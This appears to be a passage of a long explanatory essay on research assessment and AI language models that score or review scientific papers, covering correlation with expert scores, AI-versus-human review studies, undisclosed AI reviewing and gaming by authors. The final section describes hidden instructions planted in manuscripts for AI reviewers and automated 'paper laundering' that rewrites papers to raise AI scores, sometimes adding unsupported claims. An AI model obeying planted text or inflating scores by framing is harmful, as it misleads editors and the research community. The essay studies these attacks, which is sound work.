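# What research assessment reform teaches about AI systems that judge scientific work

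## What is research assessment, and where does AI already take part in it?

Research assessment means judging research, or the people who do it, to decide what to publish, whom to fund, hire or promote, and how to rank departments and universities. Two methods have long dominated it. In peer review, specialists read the work and give an opinion. In bibliometrics, analysts count publications and citations and take the counts as a sign of quality. Recently, AI systems have also begun to score, rank or review scientific work. These AI evaluators are usually large language models.

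### Peer review and citation metrics

A journal editor who receives a promising manuscript sends it to two or three specialists who had no part in the work. Each writes a report on its strengths and faults and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Computer science conferences, which count for as much as journals in that field, review papers in the same way but to a deadline. Their reviewers also score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews. Funders review grant proposals in a similar way. Reviewers are almost never paid, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the work.

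Experts also often disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Summarising the results, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Any comparison between AI and "the expert view" has to account for this disagreement.

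Citation metrics seemed to offer a cheaper and more consistent way to assess research. A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it among their references. In 2005, the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, which summarizes a researcher's whole career in one number. It is the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 25, 12, 6, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, and would still have 4 if the first paper had 2,500.

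The journal impact factor applies to journals. For 2026 it is:

impact factor = (citations in 2026 to items the journal published in 2024 and 2025) ÷ (number of research articles and reviews it published in 2024 and 2025)

Suppose a journal published 40 articles in 2024 and 60 in 2025, and other work cited them 250 times during 2026. Its 2026 impact factor is 250 ÷ 100, or 2.5. If one article drew 150 of those citations, the other 99 averaged about one each, yet every author in the journal can point to the 2.5. Hiring committees are mistaken when they treat the journal's figure as a grade for an individual article, and the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment opposes the practice.

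### Why a useful measure stops being useful

All of these numbers are proxies for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, describes research quality as a mix of originality, rigour and significance, and says that citations mainly reflect scientific significance or simply visibility. Citations still correlate positively with expert judgements of quality in most fields.

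In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the same decade, holds that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law implies that rewarding researchers for citations makes citation counts a worse guide to science. Campbell's law adds that the science itself suffers, for instance when researchers move into topics because those topics attract citations.

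A paper's citation count can be divided into two parts, one that rises with the quality of the work and one that the author can raise by other means, such as citing the paper in every later one or pressing colleagues to cite it. When nobody gains much from a high count, few authors bother with the second part, and a ranking by citations is fairly close to a ranking by quality. When promotion depends on the count, authors work on whichever part is easier to raise. The ranking would survive if everyone padded their counts equally, but some authors have fewer scruples or more willing friends than others, so it increasingly favours those who pad most.

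A validation study done before a measure is rewarded may therefore not hold afterwards, because it describes how researchers behaved without the reward. This applies to AI scores as much as to citations. AI scores that match experts' judgments on papers written for human readers may not match them once authors know that a model will grade their work.

This kind of padding is called gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. Gaming, inaccuracy and bias are three faults that are easy to confuse. Thelwall distinguishes inaccuracy, which makes any one paper, person or department more likely to get the wrong score, from bias, which means that a whole group tends to score too high or too low.

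The distinction has practical consequences. Imagine an evaluator whose scores miss the true quality of a paper by about one point, at random. Averaged over a department's 100 papers, the error shrinks to about a tenth of a point, which may be good enough for a funding formula, though it would be a poor basis for deciding one person's promotion. Now imagine an evaluator that marks ethnography half a point too low. The anthropology department ends up half a point too low however many papers it submits. Thelwall adds that the most accurate method overall might still be unacceptable if its errors fall on women, say, or on applied researchers. (A gap between two groups' averages is not yet proof of bias, since the work may really differ.)

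Unlike the other two, gaming might not show up at all in a test on old papers. Authors can also exploit an evaluator's bias if it favours something they can easily change, such as a confident tone. A bias towards something they can't change, such as their country, is unfair, but they can't game it.

### How a language model scores a paper

A large language model learns patterns from vast amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to follow requests, such as scoring a paper. Whoever runs the evaluation gives the model either the full PDF or only the title and abstract, along with a prompt, the written instructions that set out the criteria and the scale. The model then writes a review, a score or both.

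Baumann and colleagues published their prompt in full. They told the model to act as a reviewer for ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and described it as the best reviewer in the world, with very high standards. They asked it to consider quality, clarity, significance, originality, reproducibility, ethics and limitations, and the handling of earlier work. The model had to return a short summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, and a rating from 1.0 to 10.0, where 4 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, and 8 a good paper.

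The same model can give the same paper different scores on different runs because it generates text partly at random, so evaluators often average the scores from several runs. Verma's group had six OpenAI models review 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using prompts drawn from the conference's reviewer guidelines. For each manuscript, they collected three independent reviews at every setting, with scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The settings controlled how much a model reasoned before answering or, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, how random its output was. Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that the model shows on every run.

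The scores themselves are harder to interpret. In Verma's test, four of the models accepted nearly every paper and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the real conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The models had no target acceptance rate, which may explain part of the gap. But Baumann and colleagues did demand high standards, and their GPT reviewer still averaged 7.3 out of 10 where human reviewers averaged 4.3. Newer models have since replaced these, and a different prompt might lower the averages. Thelwall advises ignoring the level of the scores and using them only to rank papers that the same model scored in the same way, because a single score means little alone. An evaluator who reads "7.3" as "accept" is misusing the score, which is easy to do when it comes with a fluent page of reasons.

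Thelwall also holds that language models guess at the quality of science from patterns in the text rather than really evaluating it. That view may now be too dismissive. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had singled out as unusually good. But reviewing and scoring are different skills, and a model that writes useful reviews could still give untrustworthy scores.

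### Official use

Conferences have gone furthest in using AI, largely because they receive so many submissions. AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting, about double the previous year's number, and added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper that went to full review. In a more modest trial in 2025, ICLR had an AI agent comment on reviewers' drafts instead of on the papers. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. In 2026 NeurIPS has been randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without AI help, to compare the two. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, shows AI reviews only to authors and doesn't use them in the decision.

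Journals are more cautious, mostly because of confidentiality. The publisher Elsevier says reviewers may use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves, but may not share the manuscript with an AI tool (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has issued guidance on generative AI in applications and assessment, according to *Generative AI and the REF*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI. A few funders already use AI to screen applications.

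National assessment exercises influence the largest sums of money. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically grades university research, and its results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year. Expert sub-panels review the research in 34 subject areas (REF 2029, 2025). Citation data play a minor part in a few fields. The final criteria for the next round, published on 11 November 2026, leave the assessment with expert panels (REF 2029, 2026). In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), a Research England official called the REF "not the place to experiment" with AI, given the money at stake, and ruled out any radical change in the following round without testing first.

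The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* summarises a study of 16 institutions. Some were already using generative AI, often quietly, to review and score their own research ahead of the REF. AI is attractive because the REF is expensive, with the 2021 exercise costing an estimated £471 million. But in a survey of nearly 400 staff, between 54% and 75% strongly opposed using AI in each part of the process that the researchers asked about.

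### Undisclosed use, and the 21% figure

When a conference runs an AI evaluator, its organisers know the model and the prompt, so they can test them and tell authors about them. If a reviewer instead pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and signs the result, the conference records it as a human opinion, and the organisers can't audit the model because they don't know one was used.

More than half of the researchers in a survey that Verma cites had used AI tools while reviewing, though that includes harmless uses such as tidying grammar. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that PREreview, a platform for public reviews of papers that have not yet been through journal review, sometimes finds reviews that look AI-written but don't declare AI use. Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman, in *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, expect that panel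 members in national assessments will usually keep their AI use secret, because admitting it would invite legal challenges to the result.

The best-known figure for AI-written reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which made its reviews public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran them through EditLens, a detector sold by Emi's company, Pangram. EditLens sorts texts into five classes: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of about 76,000 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

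As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that EditLens rarely gives that label to reviews written without AI. The check doesn't show how it labels a review when the reviewer forms an opinion, writes a rough draft and has a model rewrite all of it, which may be the most common case in 2026.

Estimates of how many reviews are AI-generated seem to depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compares the points in a review with those in several AI-written reviews of the same paper, on the reasoning that models tend to raise the same issues while people raise more unusual ones. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, it labelled 5% fully AI-generated and 61% human but AI-polished, while EditLens gave 24% and 32% for the same sample. No one knows the true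 labels, but Sem-Detect probably undercounts fully AI-generated reviews, since it caught only about two-thirds of those from models it had not trained on. Correcting for that would raise its 5% to perhaps 7 or 8%, still far below EditLens's 24%.

Baumann and colleagues offer some support for the higher figure. They found 58 cases in which ICLR authors had accused a particular reviewer of using AI, and EditLens had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated. But these are likely to be the blatant cases, and Pangram had put its labels online while the papers were still being discussed, so some authors may have seen the labels before they complained. Emi also argues that AI-written reviews gave higher scores on average, as one would expect if reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. The higher scores could also come from reviewers who were too hurried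 to write their own reviews and were inclined to approve papers without much scrutiny.

The safest reading of the 21% figure is that thousands of ICLR reviews contained mostly machine-written text. The number in which AI also judged the paper could be several times smaller. The figure also doesn't measure how many reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR allowed them to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. ICLR threatened penalties for false claims and invented references, and it used detectors only to pick out cases for area chairs to examine.

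Even on the low estimate, AI judgements already feed into career decisions where no organiser chose to use them. Citation counts also spread informally before anyone wrote rules for their use, and their failures are well documented. Which of those failures recur when a language model judges research, and what kind of oversight would catch them?

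## How closely do AI scores match expert judgement?

On the evidence so far, AI scores match expert judgement moderately well, and they are more useful for sorting a large set of papers than for grading any one of them. In most recent comparisons of written reviews, readers preferred those by newer models to those by human experts. Both findings depend on what the researchers treated as the right answer, which in research assessment is usually another opinion or a count of something.

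### Scoring papers on the REF scale

Much of the evidence on scores comes from Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and a changing group of co-authors. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT on 96,800 journal articles that UK universities had entered for the 2021 REF. The method has four steps:

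1. The researchers give the model the guidance that REF panels follow, lightly reworded as instructions. It asks about originality, significance and rigour, and it sets out four grades: 1* (nationally relevant), 2* (internationally relevant), 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world leading).
2. They ask the model to score an article, and supply only the title and abstract.
3. They repeat the request, usually between 5 and 30 times, and average the scores.
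4. They check whether the articles with higher averages also received higher scores from experts.

The usual check is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the articles. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Averaging repeated runs makes ChatGPT's scores correlate much better with expert scores. In an early test by Thelwall on 51 articles, the correlation was 0.38 for single runs and 0.67 for averages over 30 runs. One explanation is that repeated answers reveal how uncertain the model is. ChatGPT is less certain of a 3* grade if it answers 3* 25 times and 4* five times than if it answers 3* all 30 times. The article with the mixed answers averages 3.17 and may well be the better of the two.

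Thelwall and Yang looked for a more efficient way to get the same information. A language model picks each piece of its answer from a list of candidates, each with a probability, and ChatGPT's programming interface can show the five most likely. If "3" has a probability of 0.7 and "4" a probability of 0.3, the weighted average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Weighted averages matched the expert results slightly better than ordinary averages did. Asking ChatGPT directly for the percentage chance of each grade made the match substantially worse.

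In most fields, ChatGPT's scores agree with expert judgement better than citation rates do, even when the citations have had years to build up. A model can also score an article on the day it appears. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) reports that agreement for articles is strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities. The study also tested ChatGPT on 1,872 statements in which departments described their research environment for the 2021 REF. The correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 subject areas and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. Only classics and clinical medicine showed a weak relationship or none.

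Those figures are high, but environment statements suit a language model unusually well. Departments write them to persuade a panel, and Kousha and colleagues note that panel members in the 2014 round had trouble separating the quality of an environment from the quality of the writing about it. If panels partly reward good writing, a model that also rewards it will agree with them.

Thelwall's advice to use the scores only for ranking follows from how closely they cluster. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, explain that models give mostly middling-to-high scores. If a model's averages for 1,000 chemistry articles all lie between 2.7 and 3.2, a score of 3.05 might be in the top tenth, although it looks like a routine 3* on the REF's scale. The ranking can therefore be informative even when every grade is wrong.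 But a rank depends on which articles are compared, so an article in the top tenth of a weak set could be in the bottom half of a strong one.

Giving ChatGPT the whole article didn't improve its agreement with the expert. In the test on 51 articles, its averaged scores correlated with the expert's at 0.60 with the full text and 0.67 with only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is only guessing. The guess can be fairly good because an abstract contains real evidence, such as a study's design and sample size, but it won't reveal errors in the body of the paper, such as a faulty proof.

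That conclusion may not hold for newer models. Nearly all of these results come from ChatGPT 4o and its smaller version, 4o-mini. Limited evidence on Google's Gemini suggests that it does better with full texts. When Kousha and colleagues tried ChatGPT 5 on the 58 environment statements from one subject area, the correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for 4o-mini.

### Departments and single papers

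The REF destroys its panels' scores for individual articles and publishes only the share of each department's work at each grade. Thelwall and Yang therefore used the department's average in place of each article's own score. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Three departments submit four papers each, and experts and an AI evaluator score them from 1 to 4. Both sets of scores list the papers in the same order.

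| Department | Experts' scores | AI scores | Average (the same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.25 |
| B | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |

The AI and the experts give each department the same average score, but they agree on only two of the 12 individual papers. The correlation between their scores is 0.08, close to zero. The paper experts rated best in department B gets the department's lowest AI score, and the one they rated worst in department C gets that department's highest. A funder that paid departments by their averages would pay the same amounts using either set of scores, but a promotion committee in department B that relied on the AI would pass over whoever wrote the department's best paper.

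Using departmental averages as a stand-in for the scores of individual papers wouldn't reveal the problem. The AI scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the departmental averages, compared with 0.54 for the experts' own scores. A real model might produce this pattern if it detected signs of a wealthy department in an abstract, such as a huge clinical trial, but couldn't distinguish that department's good papers from its bad ones. Thelwall and Yang allow for this when they write that a higher correlation with departmental averages implies a higher one with article scores "in the absence of bias".

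Using departmental averages in place of scores for single articles can also make a model look worse than it is. In clinical medicine, ChatGPT's scores for nearly 10,000 articles correlated with the departmental averages at only 0.134. But papers within a department vary so much that even a perfect copy of the panel's scores would have correlated with those averages at only 0.226. Dividing 0.134 by 0.226 suggests a correlation of about 0.6 for single articles, if the model wasn't picking up signs of the department itself.

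Langfeldt and colleagues did not need the stand-in, because the University of Sheffield's Information School let them use its private ratings of 58 articles. Two staff members reviewed each article, and a senior team then agreed a rating. Scores from ChatGPT and Gemini correlated moderately with these ratings. Real models therefore seem to do much better on single papers than the invented model, although 58 articles from one department is weak evidence.

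Researchers had the same dispute over citations. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review of the use of metrics in UK research assessment, found low agreement between citation metrics and REF panels, while other researchers found high agreement and argued for using metrics. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2019) pointed out that agreement depends heavily on the level of comparison, and tends to be low for individual publications and higher for whole institutions. They argued for comparing institutions because those are what the REF exists to assess. They also modelled how much the panels' results would vary if peer review were repeated, because it is unreasonable to expect a metric to agree with reviewers better than reviewers agree with each other. By these standards, citations agreed relatively well with peer review in physics,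 clinical medicine and public health.

Their argument applies equally to AI scores, but it supports only the use of averages. The universities in the Bristol study that quietly use AI to score their own research before the REF are judging single papers, where the evidence is weaker. They also can't assume that AI will do well in the fields where citations did. Clinical medicine was one of the best fields for citations but one of the worst for ChatGPT, at least when it scored environment statements.

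### AI reviews against expert reviews

Authors often find the written comments in a review more useful than the score. King and Worthington compared AI comments with human ones, using a sample of 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. They chose strong human reviews for the comparison, from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on a draft before the authors send it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

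Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with only the human reviewers' instructions and the other with a custom prompt and web search. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the human and AI reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area.

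Using an AI judge is an obvious weakness because AI evaluators tend to rate text by themselves or similar models more highly, a bias called self-preference. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also compared only reviews of similar length, since a longer review may look more thorough. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. Three former journal editors then judged ten pairs each without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases, or 87%.

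So the AI judge may exaggerate the margin, but it probably didn't create it. The human check also has weaknesses. It included only thirty judgements, and the editors had not read the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Someone who hasn't read a paper can tell whether a review is clear, specific and constructive, but not whether its main objection is correct. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections from other researchers: the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, very few of the papers were qualitative, and a language model drew up the criteria for comparison.

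King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 checks on the AI's claims found an error (5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (16%). These checks catch misreadings of the paper but not mistaken views about the field. Specialists' ratings also favoured the AI. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating the correctness, significance and evidence of individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. On the three measures combined, an agent running on GPT-5.2 scored 60%, while each paper's top-rated human reviewer averaged 48%.

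The AAAI-26 conference was a less controlled but more realistic test. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its draft review. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each.

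The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. This contrasts with the low error rate in King and Worthington's audit. The AAAI system was older, and respondents reported that it misread some equations and tables, which may partly explain the contrast.

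The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, which seems likely when many have just had a paper rejected, this imbalance would have lowered the average rating of human reviews. It can't fully explain the preference for AI reviews, because committee members shared it, though less strongly.

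Two comparisons at medical journals reached opposing results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) compared reviews of 119 manuscripts at BMJ Open and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and awareness of context. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. They reworded the reviews to hide their origin and had two editors score them for qualities such as focus, balance and precision. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4, and the AI reviews scored significantly higher on five of seven criteria.

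The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they assessed different qualities that are both reasonable to want in a review. One looked at the range and detail of the points raised, and several human reviewers with different backgrounds will probably notice different things. The other scored balance and a clear recommendation, which a model can provide every time but a tired cardiologist may leave out.

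### Useful comments and right decisions

King and Worthington's results cover only review comments, not publication decisions. Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers were not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, and the AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations. Turner thinks AI can now do much of the work of helping authors improve their papers, but wants an accountable person to decide what a field should read.

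The AAAI survey suggests why good comments don't guarantee good decisions. Respondents complained that the AI reviews had trouble separating serious problems from trivial ones. A list of 15 genuine faults is useful to an author, but an editor mainly needs to know whether any of them is fatal. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Nearly half said it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and nearly as many said it had found something a human would have struggled to catch.

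Zancanaro and colleagues compared AI recommendations with a journal's final decisions. The AI's recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts without a tied vote (71.9%). The researchers describe the AI reviews as non-inferior, which seems too strong for a sample this small. Half the manuscripts had been accepted and half rejected, so random guessing would match the decision about 50% of the time, and the margin of error on the AI's result runs from about 52% to 80%. However, the human reviewers had an advantage, because the journal presumably considered their reviews when deciding.

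All the AI reviews recommended either major revision or rejection. Human reviewers used the whole range, although they rarely recommended outright acceptance. An editor choosing among several sound papers would have learned little from the AI's recommendations.

### The missing true score

All 40 of those cardiology manuscripts were eventually published, including the 20 that the journal had rejected. A reviewer who recommended publishing one of those 20 counts as wrong in the study, even though another journal evidently agreed with the recommendation. Conference acceptance decisions, which AI scores can partly predict, are no more reliable a standard, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

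You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that a human review score is the product of busy people using shortcuts and shouldn't serve as a "gold label" for truth. In their model, reviewers properly check a share *q* of papers and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between the scores and the papers' true merit is then:

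correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *r*)

Here *r* is the variance of the error in judging by appearances, divided by the variance in true merit. If reviewers check one paper in five and the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.78. (The formula treats every score as a blend of checking and appearances. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, the square drops out and the figure is 0.75.)

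These numbers are illustrative, but they imply a problem for any study that grades AI by its agreement with people. An AI evaluator that scored every paper at its true merit would correlate with these reviewers at only 0.78. One that had learned to copy their reactions to appearances could agree with them more closely, because it would make the same mistakes. So beyond some point, higher agreement might indicate a worse evaluator. Nobody knows where that point is. The correlations in Thelwall's studies are only moderate, so ordinary AI error could explain much of the disagreement, but an AI that disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily wrong.

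One way around this is to create cases where the answer is known. Biswas and colleagues introduced faults into published papers and checked whether the AAAI system noticed them. It found substantially more than a model given a single plain prompt. Such tests are probably the cleanest evidence available on how well AI systems find errors. They can't test judgements of originality or importance, because nobody knows how to plant those qualities in a paper. Experts disagree most about these qualities, and assessors have long relied on citations to judge them.

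Some builders of AI evaluators have returned to citations for the same reason. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* to test whether models can judge a paper's scientific value. Their answer key, which they call a "gold standard", scores each of 300 papers from six disciplines out of 100, using a weighted sum of seven measures. Citations count for 29.5% of the score and the journal's standing, mostly its impact factor, for 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how many authors and countries the team includes.

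The weights come from old metrics too. Gao and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted citations and the journal's standing, and gave more weight to the better predictors. Citations received the largest weight because they helped predict the journal's standing, in an analysis that explained only 17% of the variation. They calculated the weights from 998 quantum-physics papers, then used the same weights for medicine and finance.

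In their own sample record, a 1998 physics paper on evaporative cooling scores 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness (how far it broke with earlier work) but only 14 for team collaboration. Its overall score is 46. With the same text and the top score for team collaboration, it would have scored 55.

The ten models tested generally did better when they had tools for looking up bibliometric data. The answer key is built largely from that kind of data, so the tools gave the models access to part of the answer, though Gao and colleagues present the improvement as a benefit of structured evidence. They also propose the benchmark as a foundation for automated research systems that must decide which ideas to pursue. Tuning such a system to score well on the benchmark would largely train it to predict citations and journal prestige, even if its instructions never included citation counts.

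## Will researchers learn to write for the AI evaluator?

If researchers start writing for a language model, its scores may stop matching those given by experts. Researchers have adapted to simpler measures before. Experiments suggest that adapting a paper to an AI reviewer takes little effort and often raises its score, though estimates of the gain range from barely detectable to more than one point out of ten.

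### Publication counts in Australia, citation thresholds in Italy

In the first half of the 1990s, the Australian government began distributing part of its university research funding according to how many publications each university produced. Linda Butler, a research policy analyst at the Australian National University, examined the results in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003). Over about a decade, Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles, rose by 25%. But its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler concluded that the funding had rewarded quantity with little attention to quality, and that researchers had responded by publishing more papers that had less influence.

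Her study became a standard warning about funding formulas. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, both Australia's output and its citation impact improved after the change, so any effect on quality was positive. The timing also weakens Butler's case, since the drop in the rankings she reported came before the formula had much time to take effect. Butler replied that her critics had misunderstood the Australian context, and part of the debate that followed was about the year in which an effect should first appear. Both sides accept that researchers published more, but it is hard to tell from a single country's record whether the papers got worse.

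The evidence from Italy is stronger because it includes a comparison with other countries. Regulations introduced from 2011 required academics to obtain a national qualification before becoming associate or full professors. In the sciences, candidates generally had to beat the median of existing professors on at least two of three measures: articles, citations and the h-index. Candidates' citations of their own papers counted.

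Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich looked for a response in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019). Their indicator, which they call inwardness, is:

inwardness = citations to a country's papers that come from the same country ÷ all citations to that country's papers

If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 300 of them come from papers with at least one author in Italy, Italy's inwardness is 30%. The researchers tracked inwardness from 2000 to 2016 in the G10, a group of 11 rich countries. Italy's trend diverged upward from the others in the years after the new rules.

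International collaboration can raise inwardness without anyone gaming citations, because a paper written jointly in Milan and Munich counts as domestic for both countries. Collaboration probably doesn't explain the Italian rise, since Italy had the lowest rate of it among the European countries in the group. However, the indicator can't distinguish authors who cited themselves from colleagues who agreed to cite one another. Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli later studied more than 15,000 individual Italian professors, allowing for differences in how much they published and with whom. They found that self-citation rates rose by nearly 10% on average after the rules came in. The change per person was modest, but it appeared across disciplines and ranks.

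### How rewards move effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples was a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores.

A small version of the model shows when this happens. A researcher divides effort between *s*, work on the science itself, which nobody can measure, and *p*, work on whatever the evaluator scores. The evaluator pays a reward *b* for each unit of *p*. The researcher also enjoys both kinds of work up to a point, and would do some of each for nothing:

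cost of effort = ½*s*² + ½*p*² + *k* × *s* × *p* − 6 × (*s* + *p*)

The number *k* describes how far work on one task makes the other more burdensome. Choosing *s* and *p* to make the reward minus the cost as large as possible gives:

*s* = (6 × (1 − *k*) − *k* × *b*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

*p* = (6 × (1 − *k*) + *b*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

If *k* is 0.5 and there is no reward, the researcher puts 4 units of effort into each task. A reward of 3 raises *p* to 8 and cuts *s* to 2, so the researcher works harder in total but does half as much science.

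That result depends on *k*. If *k* is zero, the reward has no effect on the science. If *k* is negative, meaning the tasks help each other, the reward improves the science. The Australian dispute is in effect about *k*. Writing more papers may have crowded out careful work, or it may have given people practice and taken time from things other than research. When *k* is positive and the unmeasured task matters a great deal, Holmström and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing.

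Gaming can also be so easy that it takes hardly any time away from other work. Adding three references to one's own papers takes a minute. An Italian professor who did so may have done just as much science as before. The harm was mainly that citation counts became a poorer guide to whose work mattered. Rewriting a paper with AI is closer to the Italian case than to the Australian one.

### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

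The crudest way to influence an AI reviewer is to hide an instruction in the manuscript that people can't see but a model will read. Elizabeth Gibney reported in Nature in July 2025 that scientists had put such messages in their papers. Major conferences forbid this and reject offending papers without review, and organisers can search files for hidden text. They have much less to search for when an author rewrites the visible text instead, and most conferences allow authors to use AI to help with rewriting.

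Baumann and colleagues tested what they call paper laundering, in which a language model uses an AI review of a paper to rewrite it in a single pass. They used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and four prompts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the original and rewritten versions. Across all 24 combinations of rewriting model, prompt and reviewer, the average score rose by 0.45 on a 10-point scale. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25, and no person checked the result.

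It isn't clear how much of that gain came from presentation. Most of the edits were stylistic, but the model could change anything, and it added some interpretations that the results didn't support.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, imposed stricter limits by freezing the data, tables, figures, equations and proofs. The rewriting system could rephrase the methods and results without changing their factual content, and could freely rewrite only the framing, such as the abstract, introduction and discussion. It revised more than 500 unpublished preprints over up to eight rounds. In each round it revised the paper in response to the latest AI reviews, obtained new ones and kept the revision only if the new reviews were more favourable. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

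| AI reviewer | Average before | Average after | Papers up by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
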